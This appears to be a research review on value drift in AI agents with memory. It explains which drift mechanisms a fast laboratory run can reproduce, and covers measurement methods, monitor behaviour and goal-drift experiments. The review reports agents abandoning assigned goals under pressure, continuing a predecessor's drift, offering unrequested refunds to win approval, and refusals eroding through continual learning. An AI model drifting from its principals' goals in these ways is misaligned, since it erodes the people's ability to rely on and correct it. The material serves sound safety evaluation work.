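# Step-counted and clock-dependent causes of value drift in AI agents

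## What value drift is and how deployments are compressed

Value drift in an AI agent is a lasting change in the goals, priorities or norms that the agent acts on. The agents discussed here run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code editor let the model act as well as write. If it can also carry information from one session to the next, it becomes an agent with memory, and what it does in June can depend on what happened in March.

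A model without memory starts every conversation from the same point, so a safety test from the week of its release still describes it months later. If the model has memory, the test may no longer be accurate. An early forum essay, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that agents with memories will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, and that their effective alignment (roughly, how well their conduct fits what people intended) may change as they do.

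Developers want to see such changes before their customers do, so they need to run months of use in a few hours. Whether this works depends on what causes the drift. A fast run can contain as many events as a slow one, so it can reproduce drift that depends on how many events the agent has been through. But it leaves out most of the elapsed time, so it may miss drift that depends on time passing.

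### Where an agent keeps its state

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe the general arrangement with a memory state $M_t$. At step $t$ the agent makes an observation $o_t$, retrieves a relevant piece of memory $m_t$, and chooses an action $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $Q$ is the task. The step leaves behind tool outputs, reasoning and feedback, written together as $\phi_t$. A formation operator $F$ picks out what may be worth keeping, and an evolution operator $E$ merges it into the store, resolving conflicts and dropping entries of little use:

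$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$$

The agent's past actions thus help to write the memory that shapes its next ones, and a small bias can feed on itself.

In a working product, this state can sit in four places. The first is the context window, the text the model can read at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of its tools. This text grows with every turn, and when the window fills up, the software usually compacts it by replacing the older exchanges with a summary.

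Stored notes remain after the context window empties. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps them as ordinary text files, and its *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw keeps durable facts and decisions in MEMORY.md, which it loads at the start of each session. It keeps running observations in a separate file for each date, and automatically loads the notes from today and yesterday when the user opens a fresh session.

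A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and most developers freeze them at release. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the alternative, continual learning, with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. A harmful habit in the weights is harder to fix than a harmful note, because a developer can delete the note but nobody has a reliable way to remove the habit.

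The software around the model controls when the model is called and with what input, and it has its own schedules and timers. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a standard setup creates a "proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, whether or not the user has written anything, and such a job can carry private notes from one run to the next. Another OpenClaw job, called dreaming, starts at 3:00 each night and moves material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature, also called dreaming, that runs on a schedule to review past sessions and reorganize an agent's memory between them, either automatically or after a developer has approved the changes.

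Theoretical descriptions tend to leave out these timers. In the equation above, $t$ counts steps, and nothing represents seconds or days. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides the changeable parts of an agent differently, into model, memory, tools and workflow, but its update rule also runs from task to task without reference to the date. A schedule can enter Hu and colleagues' scheme only through the choice of when to run $F$ and $E$, which they leave to the designer.

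### What counts as value drift

Value drift is lasting by definition, so a service agent that gives one angry customer an undeserved refund has made a mistake but has not drifted. Shao and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which an agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent starts offering refunds that nobody requested. Its priorities have shifted from serving the business toward getting approval, and the shift will last as long as the memory does.

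Several other changes can look like value drift from the outside. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes state drift, in which the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on a stale version of it. For example, an assistant may read a customer's new address and still ship to the old one, even though its goals haven't changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds semantic drift, which damages the agent's knowledge as repeated summarizing distorts a stored fact, and procedural drift, which damages its skill as it settles into poor ways of working. An assistant can also become chattier without any change in its goals. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracks the persona of coding assistants over very long sessions, and the changes it reports are mainly in how the assistant identifies itself and the register it writes in.

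Value drift can be hard to distinguish from forgetting. Oxford AIGI points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so the process that makes a model forget an old programming language could also make it forget to refuse. Similarly, if an agent's notes lose the line saying that payments need a manager's approval, the agent will make payments without approval, and an observer may conclude that it has stopped caring about the rule. One check is to show the agent the line again. If it then complies, the fault was recall, but if it reads the rule and still pays without approval, the fault is more likely in its priorities.

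The literature has no settled name for value drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study "goal drift", an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition drift" for changes in stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Both concepts overlap heavily with value drift, but Kaplan studies retrained models, while Arike and colleagues keep the weights fixed and vary what the agent reads.

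### How researchers measure it

One approach makes the agent choose between goals again and again. Arike and colleagues put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave it a goal in its instructions, for instance to keep the emissions of the companies in the portfolio low. Emails and news articles then pressed the case for profit. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, and calculated $\phi$, the share of the available budget that went into stocks fitting the assigned goal. The drift score is

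$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi_b$ comes from a baseline run without pressure and $\phi_e$ from the run under test. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A companion score covers inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that no longer fit the goal.

This measure has the great merit of looking at the model's conduct instead of asking the model about itself. It has a small statistical defect, because the formula turns every negative difference into zero before the results are averaged over 20 random seeds. An agent whose choices vary randomly without drifting would therefore score slightly above zero. And since the goal came from an instruction given just beforehand, the score measures how well the agent keeps to an assigned goal, which may not behave like a value learned in training.

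Related designs come closer to measuring the model's own priorities. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives the agent an explicit instruction that conflicts with something the model already favors, such as security or privacy, and counts how often the agent breaks the instruction. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) presents everyday dilemmas without such an instruction and computes a "winning rate", the proportion of cases in which the model prefers one value to another when both are at stake. If that rate fell from 0.7 to 0.4 over a deployment, it would be fairly direct evidence that the model's priorities had changed.

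Questionnaires take fewer resources to run. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the most common ones follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. The theory assumes that people's answers reflect traits that are stable across situations, but the review doubts that this is true of models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) supports this doubt with the finding that, across ten models, the priorities on a Schwartz questionnaire differed from those in forced choices between conflicting values. Kaplan's objection is one of principle, that the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself. A shift in questionnaire scores therefore shows that the model's answers have changed, but is much weaker evidence of a change in its conduct.

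*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) rates what simulated people reveal in conversation rather than relying on self-report. Its drift measure compares a simulated person's value position in their first two conversations with their position over the complete history. Because that history includes those two conversations and all others before any change, the measure understates late shifts.

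The remaining measures count refusals and broken rules. Shao and colleagues compare how often agents refuse harmful requests before and after the agents have built up memories. *Emergence World* (2026) places ten agents in a simulated world with explicit bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, so that observers can track violations over the run. These counts are easier to interpret as measures of safety than of values, since an agent that refuses less often may care less or may no longer recognize the danger.

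All of these measurements are noisy. In Kaplan's hypothetical example, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. That rise could be noise, because models answer differently each time and the AI judges that usually score them make mistakes. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much "drift" appears when there is none. Anyone who compares a fast run with a slow one needs the same precaution, since two runs at the same speed would also differ somewhat.

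### Why laboratories compress deployments

Some drift may be too slow for a short test to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a gradual deviation that takes hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites one simulation-based figure of about 1,000 interactions before behavior diverges significantly, which it treats as an order of magnitude at best. In a hypothetical example from Oxford AIGI, CodeBot's refusals also erode over thousands of exchanges.

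A developer could wait for those interactions to happen, but that takes longer than product release schedules allow. A 2026 forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, considers inventing a large memory bank and giving it to the agent. The post argues that matching the size of a real memory bank is feasible, but the chain of causes inside it is hard to fake. For example, a lesson from week two shapes a decision in week five, which produces the note that matters in week nine. Building such a chain without faking it takes months of state, which is probably impractical before release, so letting the chain form at high speed is appealing.

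A step is one countable event that can change the agent's state: a turn in a conversation, a session, a memory write or a weight update. Clock time is elapsed real time, which passes whether or not the agent does anything. The interval is the clock time between consecutive steps. The compression factor is the deployment time an experiment represents divided by the laboratory time it takes.

Published simulations compress deployments in different ways. One time step in Arike and colleagues' simulated fund represents a trading quarter, so a 30-step evaluation covers seven and a half years. *Agent Drift* (2026), which measures changes in agent teams' working habits rather than their values, uses simulated workflows with a median of 127 interactions to represent periods of 3 to 18 months. Even over the shortest period, that is fewer than one and a half interactions a day, so either the simulated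 deployment has little activity or the simulation has dropped most of its steps. Dropping steps differs from shortening the intervals between them, and if a test does both, researchers cannot tell which one changed the result.

### The same 3,600 interactions in two runs

An assistant that handles 40 interactions a day completes 3,600 in 90 days, an average of one every 36 minutes. If a laboratory runs an identical assistant through the same 3,600 interactions in six hours, one every 6 seconds, it compresses 2,160 hours into 6, a factor of 360. The laboratory cannot reach this speed by splitting the work among many machines, because each interaction depends on the state left by the previous one. Each interaction therefore has to finish in about 6 seconds, which is tight for an agent that uses slow tools.

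Both runs contain the same interactions in the same order. Causes of drift that depend only on these interactions are called step-counted mechanisms, and they should have the same effect in either run. CodeBot's eroding refusals would be an example. Users object to a refusal, most of them turn out to have a legitimate reason, and each such exchange nudges the weights toward saying yes. If every exchange triggers one update, 3,600 exchanges trigger 3,600 updates at any speed. If Survey's figure of 1,000 interactions held here, the deployment would reach it on day 25 and the laboratory run would reach it after 100 minutes.

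Other causes are clock-dependent: their effect changes with the intervals between steps or the date, even when the number of steps stays fixed. The 3:00 consolidation job is one example. With OpenClaw's default settings, the two runs would compare as follows.

| | 90-day deployment | Six-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Average interval | 36 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Consolidations at 3:00 | 90 | 0 or 1 |
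| Half-hourly checks | 4,320 | about 12 |
| Interactions covered by today's and yesterday's notes | up to 80 | up to 3,600 |

In the deployment, the nightly job processes about 40 interactions at a time, starting each night from a memory that earlier nights have edited. If repeated editing is what changes an agent's priorities, the six-hour laboratory run includes almost none of it. Scheduled checks outnumber the user's messages in the deployment, but there are almost none in the laboratory. The checks also run only in idle moments, which may be rare when a message arrives every 6 seconds.

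Sometimes a single design decision puts a mechanism in one group or the other. Lam and colleagues discuss a forgetting rule that gives each memory a weight

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, $\eta$ sets how fast the weight falls and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. They allow $\Delta\tau$ to be in conversational turns or in hours. Set $\kappa$ to 1, count each interaction as one turn, and consider a memory that the agent last used 40 interactions ago. With $\eta$ at 40 turns, its weight is 0.37 in both runs. With $\eta$ at 24 hours, its weight is still 0.37 in the deployment, where 40 interactions take a day, but 0.997 in the laboratory, where they take four minutes. Even a memory untouched since the start of the six-hour run ends with a weight of 0.78. By day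 90 of the deployment, its counterpart would have faded to practically nothing.

A laboratory can fix some of this by starting the consolidation job after every fortieth interaction, or by giving the software a virtual clock that runs faster than real time. Neither fix reproduces the changes that happen outside the laboratory. Over 90 days, a software library releases a new version, a customer changes jobs, the company rewrites its refund policy, and users learn which requests the assistant will grant if they push. Hardly any of that happens in six hours, so the assistant can adapt only to what the laboratory has thought to include.

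## What it takes for a mechanism to depend on step count alone

The six-hour run and the 90-day deployment contain the same 3,600 interactions, but that alone does not make them equivalent. To see what else they must share, write $S_n$ for everything the agent carries with it after $n$ steps: its context, its notes, its weights and the variables in its software. If each interaction counts as one step, the next state is

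$$S_{n+1} = F(S_n, x_n, \Delta_n, d_n, \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the input (the user's message and whatever the tools return), $\Delta_n$ is the time since the previous step, $d_n$ is the date and time of day, and $\varepsilon_n$ is chance, mostly the randomness in sampling a language model's output. If the software adds a timestamp to a message, the timestamp counts as part of $\Delta_n$ and $d_n$, not $x_n$.

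A step-counted mechanism must meet two conditions. The update condition is that $F$ does not depend on the interval or the date, so it reduces to a rule $G(S_n, x_n, \varepsilon_n)$. The input condition is that, given all the states and inputs so far, the probability of each possible next input does not depend on the intervals or the dates. The inputs may still depend on the agent. For example, a customer who has just received a refund may ask for another, and the condition allows this as long as the customer is equally likely to ask after 6 seconds and after 36 minutes.

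If both conditions hold, acceleration is faithful. The two runs start in the same state. The input condition ensures that their first inputs have the same distribution, and the update condition ensures that the states that follow do too. The same argument applies to each later step up to the 3,600th. Drift is a difference between what the agent favors in $S_0$ and what it favors in $S_{3600}$, so its distribution is also the same at both speeds, provided the test for drift does not depend on the clock.

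Either condition can fail without the other. A nightly job like OpenClaw's violates the update condition, because the laboratory run leaves out nearly all of the job's edits to the agent's memory, even if the users type the same words in both runs. The input condition can fail without a nightly job. Suppose every argument with a customer makes the assistant slightly more lenient. Customers tell each other that arguing works, and the share who argue climbs steadily from 5% to 30% over the 90 days. The deployed assistant has about 630 arguments. If a laboratory scripts its customers from the first week's records, when the share averages about 6%, its assistant has only about 215. The laboratory will therefore underestimate the drift, even though $F$ does not depend on time.

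Even if the nightly job counted as a step, the first example would not depend on step count alone. $F$ would no longer need the date, but the order of the steps would still depend on it. After 40 interactions, the next step would be a nightly job in one run and a forty-first interaction in the other, so the input condition would fail instead.

Some breaches of the two conditions are harmless. A timer that renames the log file every night doesn't affect the agent's priorities, and two breaches could in principle cancel out. But for each mechanism that doesn't meet both conditions, the laboratory would have to show that the breach is harmless.

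### Why an idle agent stays the same

Suppose a developer switches an agent off on a Friday and switches it on again a year later. Barring a disk fault, the files that store its weights and notes are unchanged. The model is also the same function as before. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a language model as $L: \Sigma^+ \to \Sigma^+$, a function from one non-empty string of text to another, so time is not a separate input. If the agent now receives the same message it would have received on Friday evening, each possible reply has the same probability as it would have had then.

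A model tracks the order of words, but Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState* that position in a text is not elapsed time, and that the model "does not measure time internally". They used a trained add-on to feed the number of elapsed seconds into the inner layers of a small frozen model, and had it choose actions such as refreshing an expired cache. It chose correctly in 93% of cases with the true time and in 55% without any time signal. When the researchers shuffled the times between cases, accuracy fell to 33%, because the model tended to pick the action that would have been right at the false time. These tasks had one correct answer, so the experiment measured accuracy and not values, but a value could respond to elapsed time only if some signal of that time reached the model.

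This leaves two ways for clock time to change an agent. First, the agent's own software can read a clock, through a timestamp, a timer or a schedule. Such a mechanism is clock-reading and violates the update condition. Second, the world can change, and the change can reach the agent in a message or a tool's output. Such a mechanism is world-dependent and violates the input condition.

### Time or the events that fill it

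Because every real step takes time, an effect of steps can look like an effect of time. Psychologists have argued over a similar problem since at least 1932, when McGeoch attacked the theory that human memories fade through disuse. *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (Norris, Hall and colleagues, 2018) quotes the central objection, that nobody can easily lengthen a period of disuse without also changing the events that fill it. *Integrating Decay and Interference* (Altmann and Schunn, 2002) quotes a more famous version from a later book: "In time, iron may rust and men grow old", but chemical and other events explain both. The argument about the idle agent has the same form.

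In 1965 Waugh and Norman tested whether forgetting depends on the time that passes or on the items that arrive in the meantime. They presented lists of digits, either four per second or one per second, and then asked for the digit that had followed a given one. If time caused the forgetting, people should have remembered the fast lists better, whereas if later digits caused it, only the target's position in the list should have mattered. Position mattered far more, and Waugh and Norman dismissed the small effect of speed. Altmann and Schunn reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that this effect was statistically reliable, though the data came from only four people. Participants recalled early digits better from the fast lists and late digits better from the slow ones, so the differences partly cancel in an average over the whole list. A laboratory that compared only the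 average drift of a fast run and a slow run could miss an effect of the interval between steps in the same way.

Norris and colleagues had 54 participants memorize four consonants and then name the ink colors of words for up to 12 seconds, varying the number and difficulty of the words. For sets of letters that do not sound alike, participants recalled 57% of the letters after 12 seconds with 15 easy words, 38% with 23 easy words, and 34% with 15 hard words, whose meaning clashed with their ink color. Neither time alone nor the number of words alone can explain these results, because the time was the same in all three groups and 15 hard words reduced recall at least as much as 23 easy ones. A laboratory test therefore needs to match the deployment in the kinds of steps as well as their number.

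The dispute over whether human memories decay with time remains open partly because nobody can pause a brain. The review *Visual memory* concludes that decay "does not appear to happen", and cites an experiment in which students forgot nothing further once they had fallen asleep. But Altmann and Schunn object that decay might run at a different rate during sleep. This objection doesn't apply to an AI agent, because an experimenter can halt every process that touches the agent's state, wait as long as desired, and restart from exactly the same point.

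A mechanism can depend on step count alone even though every step takes time. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* describes theories in which activities cause forgetting and merely "require time to execute". Similarly, a longer wait between steps would not change the effect of a step-counted mechanism. The duration of each step can also be irrelevant. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), 200 tokens (fragments of words) of code take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and the model has no access to the difference.

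In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool. They made three versions of each, which differed only in whether the gap before the user's last question was short, medium or long. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. Without timestamps, the models agreed with people about as often as random guessing would, as expected, since the three versions were then the same text. With timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The study measured decisions about tool use, not values. The gap could affect those decisions only if the software wrote it into the conversation, and even then the models made poor use of it.

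Engineers rely on the same criterion when they test machines. According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007), they can speed up a test by running a product more often than its owner would, as long as the number of cycles before it fails does not depend on the cycling rate, a property they call reciprocity. A laboratory assumes reciprocity when it runs rolling bearings at three times their normal speed. The assumption does not hold for a toaster that has no time to cool between cycles, because the accumulated heat makes it fail after fewer cycles. Some parts of copying machines instead survive more cycles when the machine prints faster.

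### The leaky accumulator

Heat in a toaster rises with each cycle and drains away in between. The simplest formula for a quantity of this kind is

$$s' = s \cdot 2^{-\Delta/H} + a$$

where $s$ is the level just after one step, $s'$ is the level just after the next, $a$ is the amount that each step adds, and $H$ is the half-life, the time in which half the level drains away. The interval $\Delta$ appears in the formula, so any mechanism that works like this breaks the update condition. How much it matters depends on the long-run level. With equal intervals, the level stops rising when each addition only replaces what has drained since the last one. Setting $s' = s$ gives

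$$s^* = \frac{a}{1 - 2^{-\Delta/H}}$$

If the half-life is 150 seconds, only 2.7% of the level drains in the 6 seconds between interactions in the laboratory run, and the level climbs to about $37a$. In the deployment, interactions are 36 minutes apart, which is more than 14 half-lives, so almost nothing survives from one to the next and the level stays at about $a$. If the agent changes its behavior whenever the level is above $10a$, the laboratory run would cross that threshold after a dozen interactions and stay above it for the remaining hours. The deployment would never reach it, even with ten times as many steps.

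A mechanism that drains can still depend on step count alone, provided it drains by a fixed fraction per step. If the level lost 2.7% per step instead of half per 150 seconds, it would settle at about $37a$ at any speed. If nothing drained, the level would count steps, reaching $3600a$ by the end of both runs. Only the ratio $\Delta/H$ matters in the formula, so dividing the half-life by the compression factor of 360, which gives 0.42 seconds, would reproduce the deployment's level in the laboratory.

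### Modgil's interval sweep

In *Bistable by Construction* (2026), Modgil varied the interval on recordings of real AI agents, after finding that an earlier study had accidentally set it to zero. That study, Modgil's *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), tested a monitor that watches a coding agent and estimates how frustrated a human programmer would be in the agent's place. The estimate runs from 0 to 1 and decays toward 0.10 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the estimate is at 0.7 or above. In each of five recorded runs, the estimate passed 0.7 by the twenty-first action and never fell back below it. Modgil took this to mean that the agents built up frustration faster than it could decay.

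An audit then showed that the replay software had passed an interval of zero between every two actions, so decay had never operated. In one recording, 43 actions carried no signal, and the estimate did not change on any of them. With $\Delta = 0$, the denominator of the long-run level is zero, and the estimate rises until it hits its cap. A second correction to the earlier paper further weakens the original explanation. None of the monitor's eight rules can lower frustration, so without decay the estimate could not fall, whatever the agents did.

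Modgil tested the bug in an experiment, with the hypotheses written in advance. The monitor replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions each, at nine intervals from 0 to 600 seconds. In the table below, a run counts as a constant alarm if the estimate stayed at or above 0.7 for at least 90% of the actions after first reaching that level.

| Interval | Runs that crossed 0.7 | Runs in constant alarm | Median alarms per run |
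|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150, 300 and 600 s | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the monitor as silent from 60 seconds, which is slightly too strong because one run still crossed the threshold at 60 seconds. None did from 150 seconds. Every replay used the same recorded actions, so the whole difference between speeds comes from the update condition.

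To check that the monitor's complicated design was not responsible for the collapse, Modgil built a simple leaky accumulator with the same half-life, which adds 0.15 whenever an action produces an error. It showed the same collapse, from a constant alarm with no delay between actions to no threshold crossings with delays of 60 seconds or more. The constants rule out crossings at 60 seconds, because even if every action produced an error, the accumulator would level off at $0.15/(1 - 2^{-60/150})$, or about 0.62, which is below the threshold.

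For comparison, Modgil used CUSUM, a standard statistic for detecting change, defined per observation. It rises by 0.9 after an error, falls by 0.1 after any other action but never below zero, and triggers an alarm at 1. In all 20 runs, the alarm triggered at the same actions at all nine intervals. The CUSUM formula contains no interval, so this was guaranteed, and the result is mainly a check that nothing else differed between the replays.

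Another design triggered an alarm only when the frustration estimate rose through 0.7, not continuously while it stayed above that level. This stopped the constant alarm, and each run at intervals of 0 and 1 second had exactly one. The design still depended on time, because it too triggered no alarm at intervals of 150 seconds or more.

The long-run formula explains the collapse only roughly. Given the average signal in each recording, it put the critical interval between 5.6 and 13.4 seconds, which is the right order of magnitude. But only 8 of the 20 predictions fell within the range that the sweep had found for the same run. Modgil attributes the misses to errors coming in clusters, which an average smooths out.

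Version 2 of the paper corrects three further points, none of which affects the sweep. The first two concern how fast real agents act. Modgil had timed a simple coding agent, found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, and concluded that real coding agents fall in the constant-alarm range. The timings came from a loop running one small model, gpt-5.4-mini, not from the logging tool that version 1 named. The conclusion was also too broad, since a companion paper found that a production system with stronger models acts more slowly, and on its shorter sessions the estimate never reached its cap. The third correction withdraws the significance of a 0.53 correlation between the two monitors' critical intervals, which disappears after accounting for each run's error rate.

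All of these numbers describe a monitor's state, not an agent's values. The recorded agents did exactly the same things at every interval, so the sweep contains no evidence that any agent drifted. The sweep does matter for how laboratories look for drift, because a monitor of this kind could raise alarms during a fast run about conduct it would not flag at the deployment's own pace.

### Clock-reading and world-dependent mechanisms

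The monitor's half-life is a number in a program, which makes it a clock-reading mechanism, as are the half-lives in some agents' memory stores. A time threshold can also make a mechanism depend on the clock. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from March 2026, when the company changed its coding assistant, Claude Code, so that a session idle for over an hour would lose its older reasoning. The software should have deleted the reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, and users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive.

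At one message every 6 seconds, no session is idle for an hour, so a fast test could run for any number of messages without triggering this bug. Automated tests and the staff's own use of the product missed it, although Anthropic also blames two unrelated experiments that made it harder to reproduce. The bug damaged the agent's memory of its reasons but, as far as the account goes, not its priorities. Still, a single long gap changed every later step, and a gap could damage a stored instruction about what the agent should value in the same way.

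A world-dependent mechanism needs no clock inside the agent. For example, an assistant might consult an outside data service once per interaction, with a limit of 100 requests a day. The deployment makes 40 requests a day and never reaches the limit. The six-hour run uses up its allowance in ten minutes and, unless the allowance resets at midnight during the run, gets error messages for the remaining 3,500 interactions. If the assistant keeps notes on which tools to trust, it may learn to avoid the service, and the laboratory will then report a change that the deployment would never have produced.

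Some mechanisms are of both kinds. A timer starts OpenClaw's consolidation job at 3:00, but what the job writes into MEMORY.md depends on that day's requests. The distinction is still useful, because a virtual clock can set off the timer but cannot supply the requests. Likewise, in a conversation about share prices, one of the fast-changing subjects Cheng and colleagues used, a later timestamp may lead the agent to look up the price again, but the laboratory has to supply the new price.

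## Drift from a growing context

An agent can drift during a single session because the text in its context window grows, even if its weights are frozen and none of its software runs on a timer.

The software writes a reply by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and calling the model again. With frozen weights, the 500th reply comes from the same function as the first, but the input is much longer, and replies that were unlikely at the start may have become likely. Research has concentrated on two reasons for this. Early instructions lose influence as more text follows them, and the agent tends to imitate its own earlier actions.

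### Fading instructions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones. The weights, called attention, add up to one, so each added token can reduce the instructions' share. If a model divided its attention evenly, instructions of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ other tokens would receive $P/(P+t)$ of it. Instructions of 500 tokens would have half the attention after 500 further tokens and 0.5% after 99,500. Real models divide attention unevenly and can give an important line a large share, so the formula is only a baseline.

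Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, directly measured how a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal states along the passage. Because the passage was the same, any difference had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, so each tenfold increase in distance divided it by 3.5 to 5. When Xiang raised attention to the prompt to offset its dilution, the decay stopped or reversed, which is good evidence that dilution was the cause.

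The models were small, and the passages were only about 2,000 tokens long. Using a fixed passage also removed one way an instruction can keep affecting output. In an ordinary session, an agent that follows an instruction to write in French soon has pages of French in its context, and those pages make it more likely to continue in French even if the instruction itself has less influence.

A model can also stop following an instruction that it still remembers. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) ran long conversations in which the model had to follow a stated constraint, such as a format, a role or a logical rule. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the constraint, it could still recall it when asked on a side branch of the conversation. This rules out a simple loss of information in those cases, but it doesn't establish a change in priorities, because a model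 may fail to recall a rule unless asked about it. Some of the constraints, such as formatting rules, are also very different from values.

### Imitating past actions

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

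To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history, filling it with correct answers or with errors at a chosen rate. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduced accuracy by itself. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They suggest this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of mistakes probably continues with another one. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

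The experiment measured accuracy on a bookkeeping task, not values. But if the same thing happens with conduct, each undeserved refund in the context makes another more likely.

### Tokens, turns and tool calls

Neither process involves a clock, so drift from context alone meets the update condition, unless the software writes timestamps into the text or trims it after an idle period. If the users' messages don't depend on the clock either, the drift is step-counted.

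But "step" can mean several things, and the counts differ. The main session in *ContextEcho* has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, or nearly eight steps per user message. In the simulated fund of Arike and colleagues, 64 time steps fill more than 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 per step. A coding agent that opens a large log file can add more text to its context in one tool call than a chat assistant adds in dozens of turns.

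The right quantity to count depends on the cause of the drift. Dilution should depend on the number of tokens, imitation on the number of past actions visible in the context, and pressure from users on the number of their messages that contain it. If a laboratory sped up its tests by cutting every tool output to a few lines, the test runs would have the same number of turns and tool calls as the deployment but perhaps a tenth of the tokens. They could therefore reproduce drift from imitation but miss drift from dilution.

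### Goal drift in the simulated fund

Arike and colleagues tried to find out which of these counts matters. In their basic test, an agent received emails and news articles that pressed it to abandon its assigned goal. Drift scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The agent's instructions in these runs only stated the goal. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue this goal alone nearly eliminated the drift.

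In a harder test, the agent first had to maximize profit for up to 64 steps, as a temporary means to a later goal, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of them roughly 100,000 tokens long. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell some of the old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps.

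The researchers then replaced the profit phase with a single message that repeated one token until it matched the original in length. With one exception, drift scores were much lower than before, so distance from the instructions explained little. Next they restored the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores increased with the number of these examples. Arike and colleagues conclude that imitation matters more than token distance, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The second test is also weak because an agent that copies random strings cannot operate the trading tools, and it receives the maximum drift score without having adopted a new goal.

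*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026), a follow-up, gives stronger evidence for imitation. The study tested newer models in the same simulation and scored them on their current holdings, so that an agent could recover. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift for 30 steps.

The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both previously steady, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-step phase with a different temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

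Some of this may be confusion rather than a change of priorities. After the temporary phase, most models spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In another test, a clearer instruction about old holdings made a large difference to GPT-5-mini. The effect also depends on the setting, since most models recovered in a similar test by Menon and colleagues where agents put emergency room patients in order.

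In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original instructions to require low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They had followed their original instructions faithfully, and that record influenced them more than the new instruction. An agent that imitates its earlier actions can therefore either keep to its goal or drift from it, depending on what it did early in the session. Two runs of equal length may end with very different behavior because of one early mistake, so a laboratory needs many runs to estimate how often a deployment will drift.

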